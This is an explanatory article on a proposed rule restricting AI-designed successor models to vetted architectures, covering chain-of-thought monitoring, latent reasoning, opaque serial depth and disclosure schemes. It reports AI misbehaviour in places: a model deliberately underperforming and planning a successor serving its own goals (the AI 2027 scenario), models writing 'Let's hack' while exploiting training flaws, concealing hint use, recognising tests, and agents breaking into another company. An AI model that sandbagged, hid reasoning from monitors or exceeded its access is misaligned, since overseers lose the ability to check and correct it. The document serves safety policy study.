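# Restricting AI-designed successor models to vetted architectures and training methods

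## What is being proposed, and the terms it uses

Restricting AI-designed successor models to vetted architectures and training methods is a proposed safety rule for a period in which AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. Under the rule, those systems may improve their successors only within vetted designs. A vetted design is a combination of architecture (the structure of a model's computation) and training method (the procedure that sets the model's internal numbers) on which researchers have tested named safety tools and found that they work. An AI system could still give its successor more data, more computing power or better exercises. But it could not use a new architecture that nobody knows how to inspect, however well it scored, until researchers had adapted their tools to it and tested them again. Supporters want the gains of automated research without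 models that people cannot check, though the rule would give up any further gains from the excluded designs.

### Tokens, layers and the need to write things down

Nearly every leading AI system is a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Engineers call one run through the layers a forward pass.

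During a pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result reached in a high layer can therefore get back to the low layers only through a token that the model has written. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem needs 300 steps, each depending on the one before. If a layer can do about one step, the model cannot finish in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. The text that a model writes for itself while working on a problem is its chain of thought.

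Each token a model writes carries little information. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) calculate that with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the numbers inside the model. The list that moves between layers holds thousands of such numbers. A model that fed this list straight back to its bottom layers could pass itself over 1,000 times more information than a token allows. This would be latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers instead of in written text. Researchers call it "neuralese" when the numbers replace text between steps. A milder change is the looped transformer, which passes data through some of its layers several times before producing a token. Both changes increase a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the chain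 of computation it can perform without passing through anything a human can read.

Developers first pre-train a model by running it on an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. When the grader scores only final answers, training doesn't directly push the chain of thought to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues see this as a safety opportunity, because the chain of thought may then contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

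### Architecture, training method, scaffolding

Looping some of a model's layers changes its architecture, and OpenAI has reportedly done this in its Astra model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* A change of training method, such as penalizing long chains of thought, alters the model's behavior but not its structure. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and other model instances to work with. One example is a file of notes that an agent rereads at the start of each session, which a developer can add without changing the model's weights.

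Some designs are hard to classify under these definitions. *AI 2027* describes a long-term memory, shared by many copies of a model, that stores lists of numbers instead of text. A developer could call this scaffolding because the memory can be detached from the model. But it would let one copy pass thoughts to another in a form that no person can read, and a rule that exempted all scaffolding would not restrict it.

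Restricting architecture alone would leave a gap, because training methods may also affect how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better text prediction in pre-training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes in its account of the study that, in separate trials, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

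Pre-trained models get better at predicting text as they grow, even when their design doesn't change, and the OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Vetting would therefore have to specify a model's scale as well as its architecture, because a design that passed its tests at one size may fail them at a larger one.

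### The safety tools, and why their evidence may not carry over

Developers have three families of tools for judging or watching a model: they read its written reasoning, examine its internals and test its behaviour.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the reasoning a model writes out for itself and flags anything suspicious. Its usefulness depends on the model's monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect what the model is doing or intends from its chain of thought and actions. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect monitorability. The first is that a transformer needs to write down its reasoning on hard enough tasks. The second is that it tends to do so on easier tasks too, and models exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack". The second reason is weaker because a model could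 lose or override this tendency.

The written record is also incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a test by the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak answers that researchers rely too much on tasks easy enough to solve without written reasoning, where the text may play no part in reaching the answer. His answer is fair for dangers that take long planning, but less reassuring about harmful acts that need little thought.

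Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. One of their simpler tools is the probe, a small classifier that they train to recognise, for example, deception in those numbers. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable oversight of AI agents. Behavioural testers don't need access to a model's internals. They give the model tasks and watch what it does, sometimes in honeypots, which are staged situations where misbehaviour seems likely to go unnoticed.

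Evidence from one design does not automatically hold for another, for reasons that differ between tools. The case for reading a chain of thought is that a hard task takes more successive operations than one pass allows, so the model must write, and that pre-training gave it the habits of human language, which make what it writes legible. Latent reasoning removes the need to write, and enough looping would weaken that need. Long reinforcement learning may make the model's language less plain. Korbak says his claim is specific to transformers, and he thinks a move to architectures that do more of their reasoning in latent form is probably the most worrying threat to it.

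Probes also depend on a model's design, because researchers fit each one to the activations of a particular model, and a model with a different structure has different activations in different places. In a looped transformer, for example, the same layer runs several times per token, and a probe fitted to one run might give wrong results on the others. Researchers could train new probes, but they would have to measure their error rates again.

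Behavioural tests transfer best because they need only inputs and outputs, but they still depend on the other tools. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real coding work. If the models had reasoned without writing it down, the testers would have seen the behaviour but not the suspicion behind it.

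Some researchers already make the argument for a system's safety depend on its design. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will not cause serious harm. It concludes that advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs [large language models] with monitorable chains-of-thought". The paper also raises the possibility of training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. If researchers could show that such translation worked, the case for holding designs fixed would weaken considerably.

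### Why automated design makes the problem harder

A safety team has to re-check its tools whenever a design changes, whether people or AI changed it, and AI designers may make changes too fast for the team to keep up. *AI 2027* measures this speed with a "progress multiplier", the pace of algorithmic research with AI help divided by its pace without. In the story, the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, so each month brings ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If people then took three months to validate their tools on a new design, the designers would have made thirty months of ordinary progress in the meantime. The company in the story is fictional, and the forecasters have since moved their estimates later, but the same problem arises at any multiplier high enough that designs change faster than people can test them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of its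 monitorability study, has given a similar warning about the real industry. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, he said AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring and safety improve.

AI systems can surely do much of the re-testing, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the results, and the system reporting them may be the one whose design choices are in question. That system may be imperfectly aligned, meaning that its aims differ somewhat from those its developers intended. *AI 2027* describes an extreme scenario in which a model called Agent-4 deliberately underperforms in research that might expose it, and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

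An automated designer could make its successors harder to monitor without intending to. Written reasoning costs money because the model must compute every token. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. An automated designer told to cut the cost of each solved task would tend to prefer the short chain of thought. Human engineers have the same incentive, but an automated designer would act on it across far more candidate designs, with fewer people who understood each one.

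### Where the idea came from

The story in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depends on a change of architecture. In March 2027, thousands of automated researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find a way to supplement their written reasoning with neuralese, and the next model, Agent-3, incorporates it. *AI 2027* also explains why, to the authors' knowledge, no leading company had yet done this. In pre-training, a transformer can practise predicting every token of a known sentence at once. With neuralese, each step needs the numbers from the step before, so the model must process the sentence one token at a time, which uses its chips inefficiently. The authors guessed that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, and said that if the first automated researchers still reasoned in mostly faithful English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Scott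 Alexander, one of the authors, treats the switch as pivotal in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

The scenario has two endings, and the proposal resembles the slower one. In that ending, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, which has to think in English. This slows the company down, since Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 only 20-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, catch its plotting and learn how its training went wrong. They keep roughly the same architecture for Safer-2 and fix the training method. Safer-3 then returns to an advanced architecture like Agent-4's, which Safer-2 can read but people cannot. The scenario therefore includes a retreat to readable designs and a later readmission of advanced ones, though the readmission depends on trusting one AI to read another. The authors said that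 this ending was not a recommendation. They have since recommended an international deal with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere listed four ways in which the monitorability of a model's chain of thought could degrade. Three concern training: more reinforcement learning, direct pressure on the chain of thought, and indirect pressure through the scoring of final answers. The fourth is the use of novel architectures. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in training and deployment decisions. For instance, a developer might consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and document the decision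 if it deployed the model.

That request to weigh monitorability falls well short of a ban. The same paper warns that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could block better safety methods, such as training that rewards sound reasoning directly. Supporters of a design rule can cite the paper for their premise, but not for the rule itself.

In November 2026 Pachocki went further and proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, and other measurements. His proposal also has developers wait for better tools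 to understand and monitor AI, but it limits how capable a model may become rather than which designs may produce it.

### The questions a rule-maker must answer

A company, industry body or government that writes such a rule has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What should the rule restrict: named designs, a measured property of designs, or the results of safety tests?
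2. How much reasoning can a given design hide, and how can anyone measure it before training a large model?
3. Which changes break which safety tools? A ban on harmless changes costs progress and buys no safety.
4. How much progress comes from new architectures, and how much could AI systems still achieve without them?
5. How should the rule apply to an AI system that proposes, runs and judges its own experiments?
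6. How can an outsider check which architecture and training method a developer used?
7. Why would a developer break the rule, and what could make compliance the better choice?
8. If unused designs accumulate while the rule is in force, what happens when developers adopt them all at once?
9. What evidence should admit a new design, and at what scale and with how much freedom should developers first use it?

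## Choosing what the rule restricts: designs, measured properties or test results

A rule-maker can restrict the designs that developers use, some measurable property of those designs, or the results that finished models get on safety tests. A weaker rule only requires developers to publish what they have built and how well they can monitor it. The same model can comply with one of these rules and violate another. Compliance with some of them can be checked before the developer pays for training, and with others only afterwards.

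### One model under four rules

Suppose a company's current model has 100 layers, and the AI system that does its research proposes a successor with 80. The successor would run each token through its middle 40 layers three times and the other 40 once, for a total of 40 + (3 × 40) = 160 layers of computation. Its chain of thought would be half as long as the current model's, and it would cost less to run. The example resembles Astra. Kahn (2026) also reported in Fortune that Astra has looped layers, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, as Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

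With a list of approved designs, the company would check whether the successor's design is on it. If the list covers only transformers that run each layer once per token, the company cannot train the successor until someone has tested safety tools on looped models and added those models to the list, even though an ordinary transformer with 160 layers would do as much computation per token. But if the entry is just "transformer", the company will argue that it covers looped transformers.

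A ceiling on opaque serial depth would apply regardless of where the depth comes from. It would treat the company's design like an ordinary 160-layer model, allowing both under a ceiling of 200 layers and prohibiting both under a ceiling of 120. The company could work out whether its design complied before training anything.

Under a gate on test results, the company would train the successor and then test whether its monitors could still catch the model when it tried to do harm. If the monitors failed, the company would have to improve them or undo the looping, after already paying for the training run. Under a disclosure rule, it could train and release the successor whatever the test results, as long as it published them and reported the 60% increase in depth.

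### A list of approved designs

The simplest version of the proposal to hold AI designers to vetted designs is an approved list with a procedure for adding entries. Some researchers would prefer to forbid neuralese by name, which amounts to a list of banned designs. A banned list lets developers use a design that nobody has thought of yet, while an approved list does not. This difference matters more when AI systems do the designing, because a system that searches through thousands of candidates may well find one that has the same effect as a banned design but doesn't match any description on the list. An approved list would stop developers from using that design, but it would also make every harmless new design wait for approval.

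The rule's writers also have to decide how specific each entry should be. An entry that says only "transformer" would also allow looped transformers. If entries fix every layer size, the company needs a new one whenever it makes an ordinary model slightly bigger. Parties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would face the same difficulty, because the treaty would prohibit dangerous AI research as well as limit the scale of training.

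Training methods are harder to list than architectures. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces a loss of monitorability to graders that reward something other than what the developer wanted. Two models could share an architecture and a reinforcement learning procedure and differ only in how well their graders worked. A list of approved methods would have to describe the graders to distinguish these models, and a large training run may use many graders.

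The closest thing to a list of vetted architectures from the industry itself is a preference stated by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a January 2026 issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Forum recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, which include standard transformers, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It also recommended that they create and publish tests of monitorability, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, the Forum suggests that a developer might forgo a change that would slightly increase a model's capability but make its chain of thought much harder to read.

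That example is the easiest case, because the gain is small and the loss is large. The looped successor offers a substantial saving, but nobody has measured the loss, and the Forum gives no guidance for such a case. Two of its norms apply only "all else equal", and it says other considerations may override its recommendations. Still, the Forum states a condition for ending its preference for readable architectures, and any approved list would need such a condition too.

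### A ceiling on a measured property

Opaque serial depth is the most developed candidate for a ceiling. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define a version of it that counts only text rooted in human language as readable. An assessor can determine it before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Sheffield and colleagues consider it more clear-cut than a test of monitorability, whose result depends on which tasks the testers choose and how they elicit the model's abilities. They accept that novel architectures may require some judgement.

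In the open-weight models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, whose developers publish the weights, depth mostly followed the number of layers and had grown slowly. A full-bandwidth transformer, a latent-reasoning design, could increase depth enormously. This suggests that a rule-maker could set a ceiling on depth well above today's models and still exclude the most worrying designs. The looped successor would probably pass. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track depth and report it alongside direct measurements of monitorability, but they don't propose a ceiling.

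The measure is precise because it omits some factors. By construction, ordinary post-training does not change it, even when reinforcement learning makes a model's chain of thought illegible in practice. So a company could comply with the ceiling with a 160-layer model, then train it until nobody could follow what it wrote. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might also pick up skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding information in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues would have developers flag such training.

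Communication between models is another gap. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that models could exchange parts of their stored internal numbers while their combined depth hardly rose. This resembles the shared numerical memory in *AI 2027*. One cruder trick is to build a model that reasons in numbers and merely encodes them as words. Sheffield and colleagues wrote a clause to exclude it. An automated designer that optimizes against a fixed formula may find other tricks.

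Redwood suggests a second property that could catch some of what depth misses. A company could measure how much a change of architecture or training method improves a model's performance without a chain of thought, compared with its performance overall. A disproportionate improvement without the chain of thought would be a warning. Because this property depends on performance instead of structure, it can detect changes in training, but someone has to train at least a small version of the model and project the result to full size.

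### A gate on test results

By August 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had proposed a test that he hoped would satisfy both supporters and sceptics of chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would agree to use a model, even internally, only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would try hard to elicit the model's ability to evade the monitor, because the test concerns what the model can do, not what it is inclined to do. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. Hubinger thought the agreement might begin as a joint statement by the companies.

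He thinks latent reasoning would be harmful almost entirely because it would make it easier for a model to hide sabotage. People who are less worried about latent reasoning mostly answer that interpretability tools will be able to read it. If they are right, their models will pass, and if not, the company can unblock the model by improving its monitoring or undoing the change that weakened it. Neither side has to concede the argument about designs in advance. The gate would also work if ordinary scaling eroded the chain of thought without any change in design, though another participant pointed out that this makes it partly a cap on capability.

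The most detailed reply came from someone who preferred this gate to no commitment but wanted a commitment about architecture. The respondent argued that a gate delays the dispute until a team has put great effort into a model and the company has strong reasons to ship it. People would argue over whether the testers had pushed the model fairly, or whether an improved monitor was now good enough, and the respondent expected the pressure to favour deployment every time. Changing the architecture would mean retraining the model, so the company would probably look for a half-measure, such as a little extra training to improve monitorability.

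OpenAI's release of Astra is some evidence of this pressure. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, safety testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had not adopted Hubinger's gate, so this does not show that companies would ignore one. Rodriguez also says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, so companies do sometimes accept expensive delays. A gate is also less reliable if models recognise tests, as she says Astra did around half the time. Hubinger's testers would try to measure what a model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do, but a model that recognised the test might still hold back.

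The respondent next objected that tests cover only the behaviours researchers already know to look for. At present a chain of thought can reveal things that nobody designed a test to find, and a company that relied on test scores alone would overestimate its safety. A passing score also doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the monitor. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

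One participant answered that clear evidence of harm makes it easier to get a design pulled from the next training run. The respondent agreed, but doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because a new architecture might change how fast unwritten reasoning improves but make little difference to it at first. Suppose this ability normally improves by 10% per generation of models, and a new design raises the rate to 20%. After one generation the new design is about 9% ahead, which testers might attribute to noise. After four generations it is about 42% ahead, and the company may have built its software and research plans around the design.

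The Astra case supports parts of both positions. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) reports that for years models' capability without a chain of thought grew about half as fast as their capability with one, and that Astra seems to have broken from this trend with a massive increase. If looping caused the jump, which remains unproven, the harm showed up in a single generation, sooner than the respondent feared. But it showed up in a finished model, which the company released.

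The respondent suggested combining the two commitments. An agreement on architecture would somewhat reduce reliance on the tests, give interpretability researchers more time and, the respondent thought, make scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) less likely. The gate would still apply to losses that came from training or scale, so the looped successor would have to be under the ceiling before training and pass the tests afterwards. Combining them seems sound because depth and test results miss different things, although either check could reject a harmless model.

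Researchers at Google DeepMind have moved in a similar direction. In Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview, Rohin Shah, who heads the company's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, argued that the safety community should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations and build up expert oversight. Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan have since called for developer commitments, or potentially regulation, to preserve transparent architectures. According to Davies and Bearman, they would also require developers to show that any departure from written reasoning had not made models harder to monitor. Like Hubinger's gate, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it singles out departures from written reasoning for scrutiny.

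### Disclosure without a limit

The respondent to Hubinger also liked a variant in which developers would publish their monitorability results and outsiders would check the methods, but developers would not need a minimum score. Without a minimum score, developers have less to gain from gaming the tests and can include newer tests that are too unsettled to decide whether a model may be used.

Redwood Research set out the fullest version of such a scheme on 10 September 2026. It asked companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning or latent communication between models their architectures may allow. Redwood suggests depth as the least intrusive measure, and says outsiders could verify it by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. It also asked companies to share their evidence about how monitorability varies across architectures and training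 methods. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets redacted. This might happen every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new method produced a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

The remaining request is for each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks could degrade monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that a suspect design did not, and how it intends to trade performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know how much the company invests in such architectures, for example as a share of its research computing power. This request comes closest of the three to a restriction, because the company would write down its own test for accepting a design before it had a model to defend.

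Redwood defines near-frontier models as all general-purpose models inside a company that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that the company never plans to release, but excludes specialised image generators. The looped successor would therefore fall under the scheme while still a prototype if it met that threshold. Redwood includes prototypes because public understanding of new architectures has to keep up with private research, and because a company can drop a design more easily at an early stage.

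Disclosure would be enough if companies acted on what they published, but competition may stop them. In September 2025, Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*: all developers might be better off if they kept their models readable, yet each could fear that rivals would overtake it with cheaper, unreadable ones. In their analysis, the policy response depends on how the "monitorability tax", meaning what a developer loses overall by preserving monitorability, compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is low, voluntary agreements between companies may hold. If it is higher, governments might have to regulate or make monitorability a condition of their own purchases. If regulation threatened to drive research abroad, an international agreement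 might be needed.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would lose by avoiding neuralese. Delaney and colleagues informally surveyed people working on technical AI safety, whose median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time artificial general intelligence arrives, though guesses varied hugely. One coauthor thought coordination would probably fail if the difference were more than roughly threefold. Whatever the loss turns out to be, the paper recommends that developers refine their monitorability tests and publish the results, that governments build the means to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring the next architectures in case the effort to preserve the present ones fails.

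Developers have followed part of this advice. OpenAI has undertaken to report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitorability remains an important layer in its safety strategy. When Davies and Bearman, whose report also comes from IAPS, examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026, they looked for five things:

- whether outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture
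- whether the text is legible
- whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning
- how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the chain of thought instead of only watching actions

They credited all three developers with full disclosure on the last item and partial disclosure on the other four.

Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to the developer, partly because a fixed benchmark would be easier to game. As a result, outsiders have trouble comparing companies, a problem Davies and Bearman also complain about in their audit. They would give raw chains of thought only to qualified third parties. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing them because it fears developers would start making their models' reasoning more presentable to the public.

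OpenAI's report on Astra is the best test so far of what disclosure alone achieves. The company disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models and drew considerable criticism, but it released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. A company deciding whether to build the looped successor could cite Astra as a precedent for building it and reporting the loss of monitorability.

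### Better tools instead of banned designs

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, doubts that anyone should try to preserve written reasoning by restricting architectures. In July 2026 he attended a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring where some participants wanted to ban recurrent architectures, which feed internal results back in for further processing. He would rather researchers developed better tools for monitoring internal states.

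Potts points out that an ordinary transformer already does a lot of computation that it never writes down, both when reading a prompt and when producing each token. A ban on recurrence cannot bring all of that into the text. The text a model does write may also misrepresent the causes of its answer. He found it odd that people who expected very fast progress took comfort in today's models being bad at this kind of deceit. He therefore thinks researchers will have to understand internal states in any case. He concedes that this conclusion is convenient for an interpretability researcher, and that he has little confidence that existing tools will suffice.

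The evidence for those tools is mixed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes one experiment that supports Potts. A researcher gave a latent-reasoning model a hidden flaw, and probes could detect the misaligned reasoning even when the model's output looked fine. Attempts to translate latent reasoning back into readable steps have been less successful. One method, specific to mathematics, recovered only part of the intermediate calculations.

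Probes can also look better than they are. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports tests of internal-state monitors on three families of models that use software tools and may encounter malicious instructions. The monitors' early warnings mostly reflected whether a model had seen such an instruction, not whether it would obey. When the comparison was set up properly, the monitors could predict obedience, but so could a classifier trained on text. Access to the internals therefore gave no clear advantage over reading the text in that setting.

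*How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* provides similar evidence from a different kind of architecture, a model that refines a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. The paper reports progress in understanding how the model works, but still judges it less transparent in this respect than comparable models of the usual kind. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought far outperformed monitors given only actions and final outputs. The comparison did not test monitors of internal states, the alternative Potts prefers, but it does indicate how much developers could lose by giving up readable text now.

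Potts argues persuasively that written reasoning cannot be the permanent basis for safety, and that a rule requiring all computation to be written as text would fail. His argument is weaker against a temporary restriction, because the tools he wants do not yet work well enough to replace the written reasoning that latent reasoning would take away. The restriction would conflict with developing those tools mainly if it stopped researchers from building the models they need to practise on. A rule-maker could avoid this by exempting small experimental models from the list or ceiling.

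### The four forms compared

Costs of error run in both directions, since a rule can block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

| Form | Clarity | Timing | Room for gaming | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | High for familiar designs, low at the edges of an entry | Before training | Developers can present a new design as a variant of an old one, or put the change into training or scaffolding | Harmless designs wait for testing; a bad entry opens an unreadable design to every developer |
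| Ceiling on depth | High, with some judgement for novel designs | Before training | Models can share internal numbers at little extra depth; training can make the text unreadable | A low ceiling blocks harmless deep models; a high one admits hidden reasoning |
| Gate on test results | Lower, because testers must agree on tasks and on how hard to push the model | After training, before use | Developers can press for easier tests; models may recognise a test and hold back | A wrong failure wastes a training run; a wrong pass puts a model to work that can evade its monitor |
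| Disclosure | Moderate, because companies measure the same things differently | During research if reports cover prototypes, otherwise at release | Developers can choose flattering tests | A false alarm costs the developer some reputation; a true one may not stop the release |

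## Measuring how much reasoning a design can hide

A ceiling on opaque serial depth is workable only if two assessors get the same number for the same design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind gave the first formal definition of this depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model's whole computation as one large network of simple operations and mark the points where a person could read the contents. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next. Each token in a chain of thought is a marked point, so the count restarts whenever the model writes one.

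### One small model, three designs

If each layer counts as one step, a standard transformer with four layers has an opaque serial depth of four, however much it writes. This is because a path that avoids the written tokens can only move from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it from one token to the next.

Now suppose that layers 2 and 3 run three times before the model produces a token. The path goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8, the same as for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The depth stays at eight for a long text if each loop keeps its own store of numbers for attention to read. In some looped designs the loops share one store, so the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop computed on the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.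 Multiplying layers by loops would therefore give the wrong depth for these designs.

The third design feeds the output of the top layer straight back to the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. Each step adds four layers to the path, so the depth after 1,000 steps is 4,000. The architecture does not limit how many steps the developer can allow.

### From layers to operations

Layers are a poor unit for a rule because engineers disagree about what counts as one. Many models rescale their numbers between layers, and an assessor could count that step as a separate layer or as part of another. An attention layer also involves more successive operations than a simple multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. They treat the model as a circuit of gates, each of which either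 combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another even with unlimited processors.

For a function f that a network computes, their definition is:

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

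The circuits may be no larger than a polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without this limit, an enormous table listing the output for every possible input could replace a deep computation. The opaque serial depth of a model is the largest Depth of any function that computes one readable point from the readable points before it.

The definition concerns the function, so it doesn't matter how the developer's software runs it. For example, Sheffield and colleagues assign Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer. Although Mamba passes an internal state from each token to the next, which looks like unlimited feedback, an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel.

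Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and a developer already has one in the model's code. To calculate this bound, an algorithm starts at each readable point and works backwards, stopping at the previous readable points. It adds each operation's depth to the depth of the deepest branch feeding into it. An operation on one or two numbers has depth 1. Adding up n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because gates can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

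Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies an activation function (1), which counts as 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four results (2) and applies the function (1), which counts as 4. The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the results (2), which counts as 3. The total is 9.

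They did the same by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. The smallest, with about a billion parameters and 26 layers, has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in its context. That is 4,490 at its maximum of 32,768 tokens. The bound hardly rises with T because 22 of the layers attend to only the last 512 tokens. The bounds for the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662, so the largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but a bound only 2.6 times as high.

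Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours. The researchers also published a calculator that reads a model's code and takes seconds, although its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are 27% to 29% higher than the hand-calculated ones. It needs no trained weights, so a company could run it on every design an AI system proposed. A design whose bound is below the ceiling complies, but one whose bound is above it may also comply and need a tighter calculation to show it.

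The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixing experts probably reduces depth. The comparison is weak evidence because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and was set to a context of about 128,000 tokens.

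The choice of architecture matters far more than differences of this size. The table gives the researchers' bounds, without constant factors, for a model with L layers that pass lists of D numbers between them. The row for looped models follows Sheffield and colleagues.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | Four-layer example over 1,000 tokens or unwritten steps, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 4 |
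| Looped transformer with separate stores | As above, counting each repeat of a layer | 8 |
| Recurrent blocks that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | About 1,000 |
| State fed back to the bottom layer for N steps | N × L × (log T + log D) | 4,000 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D | No limit |

### Deciding what counts as readable

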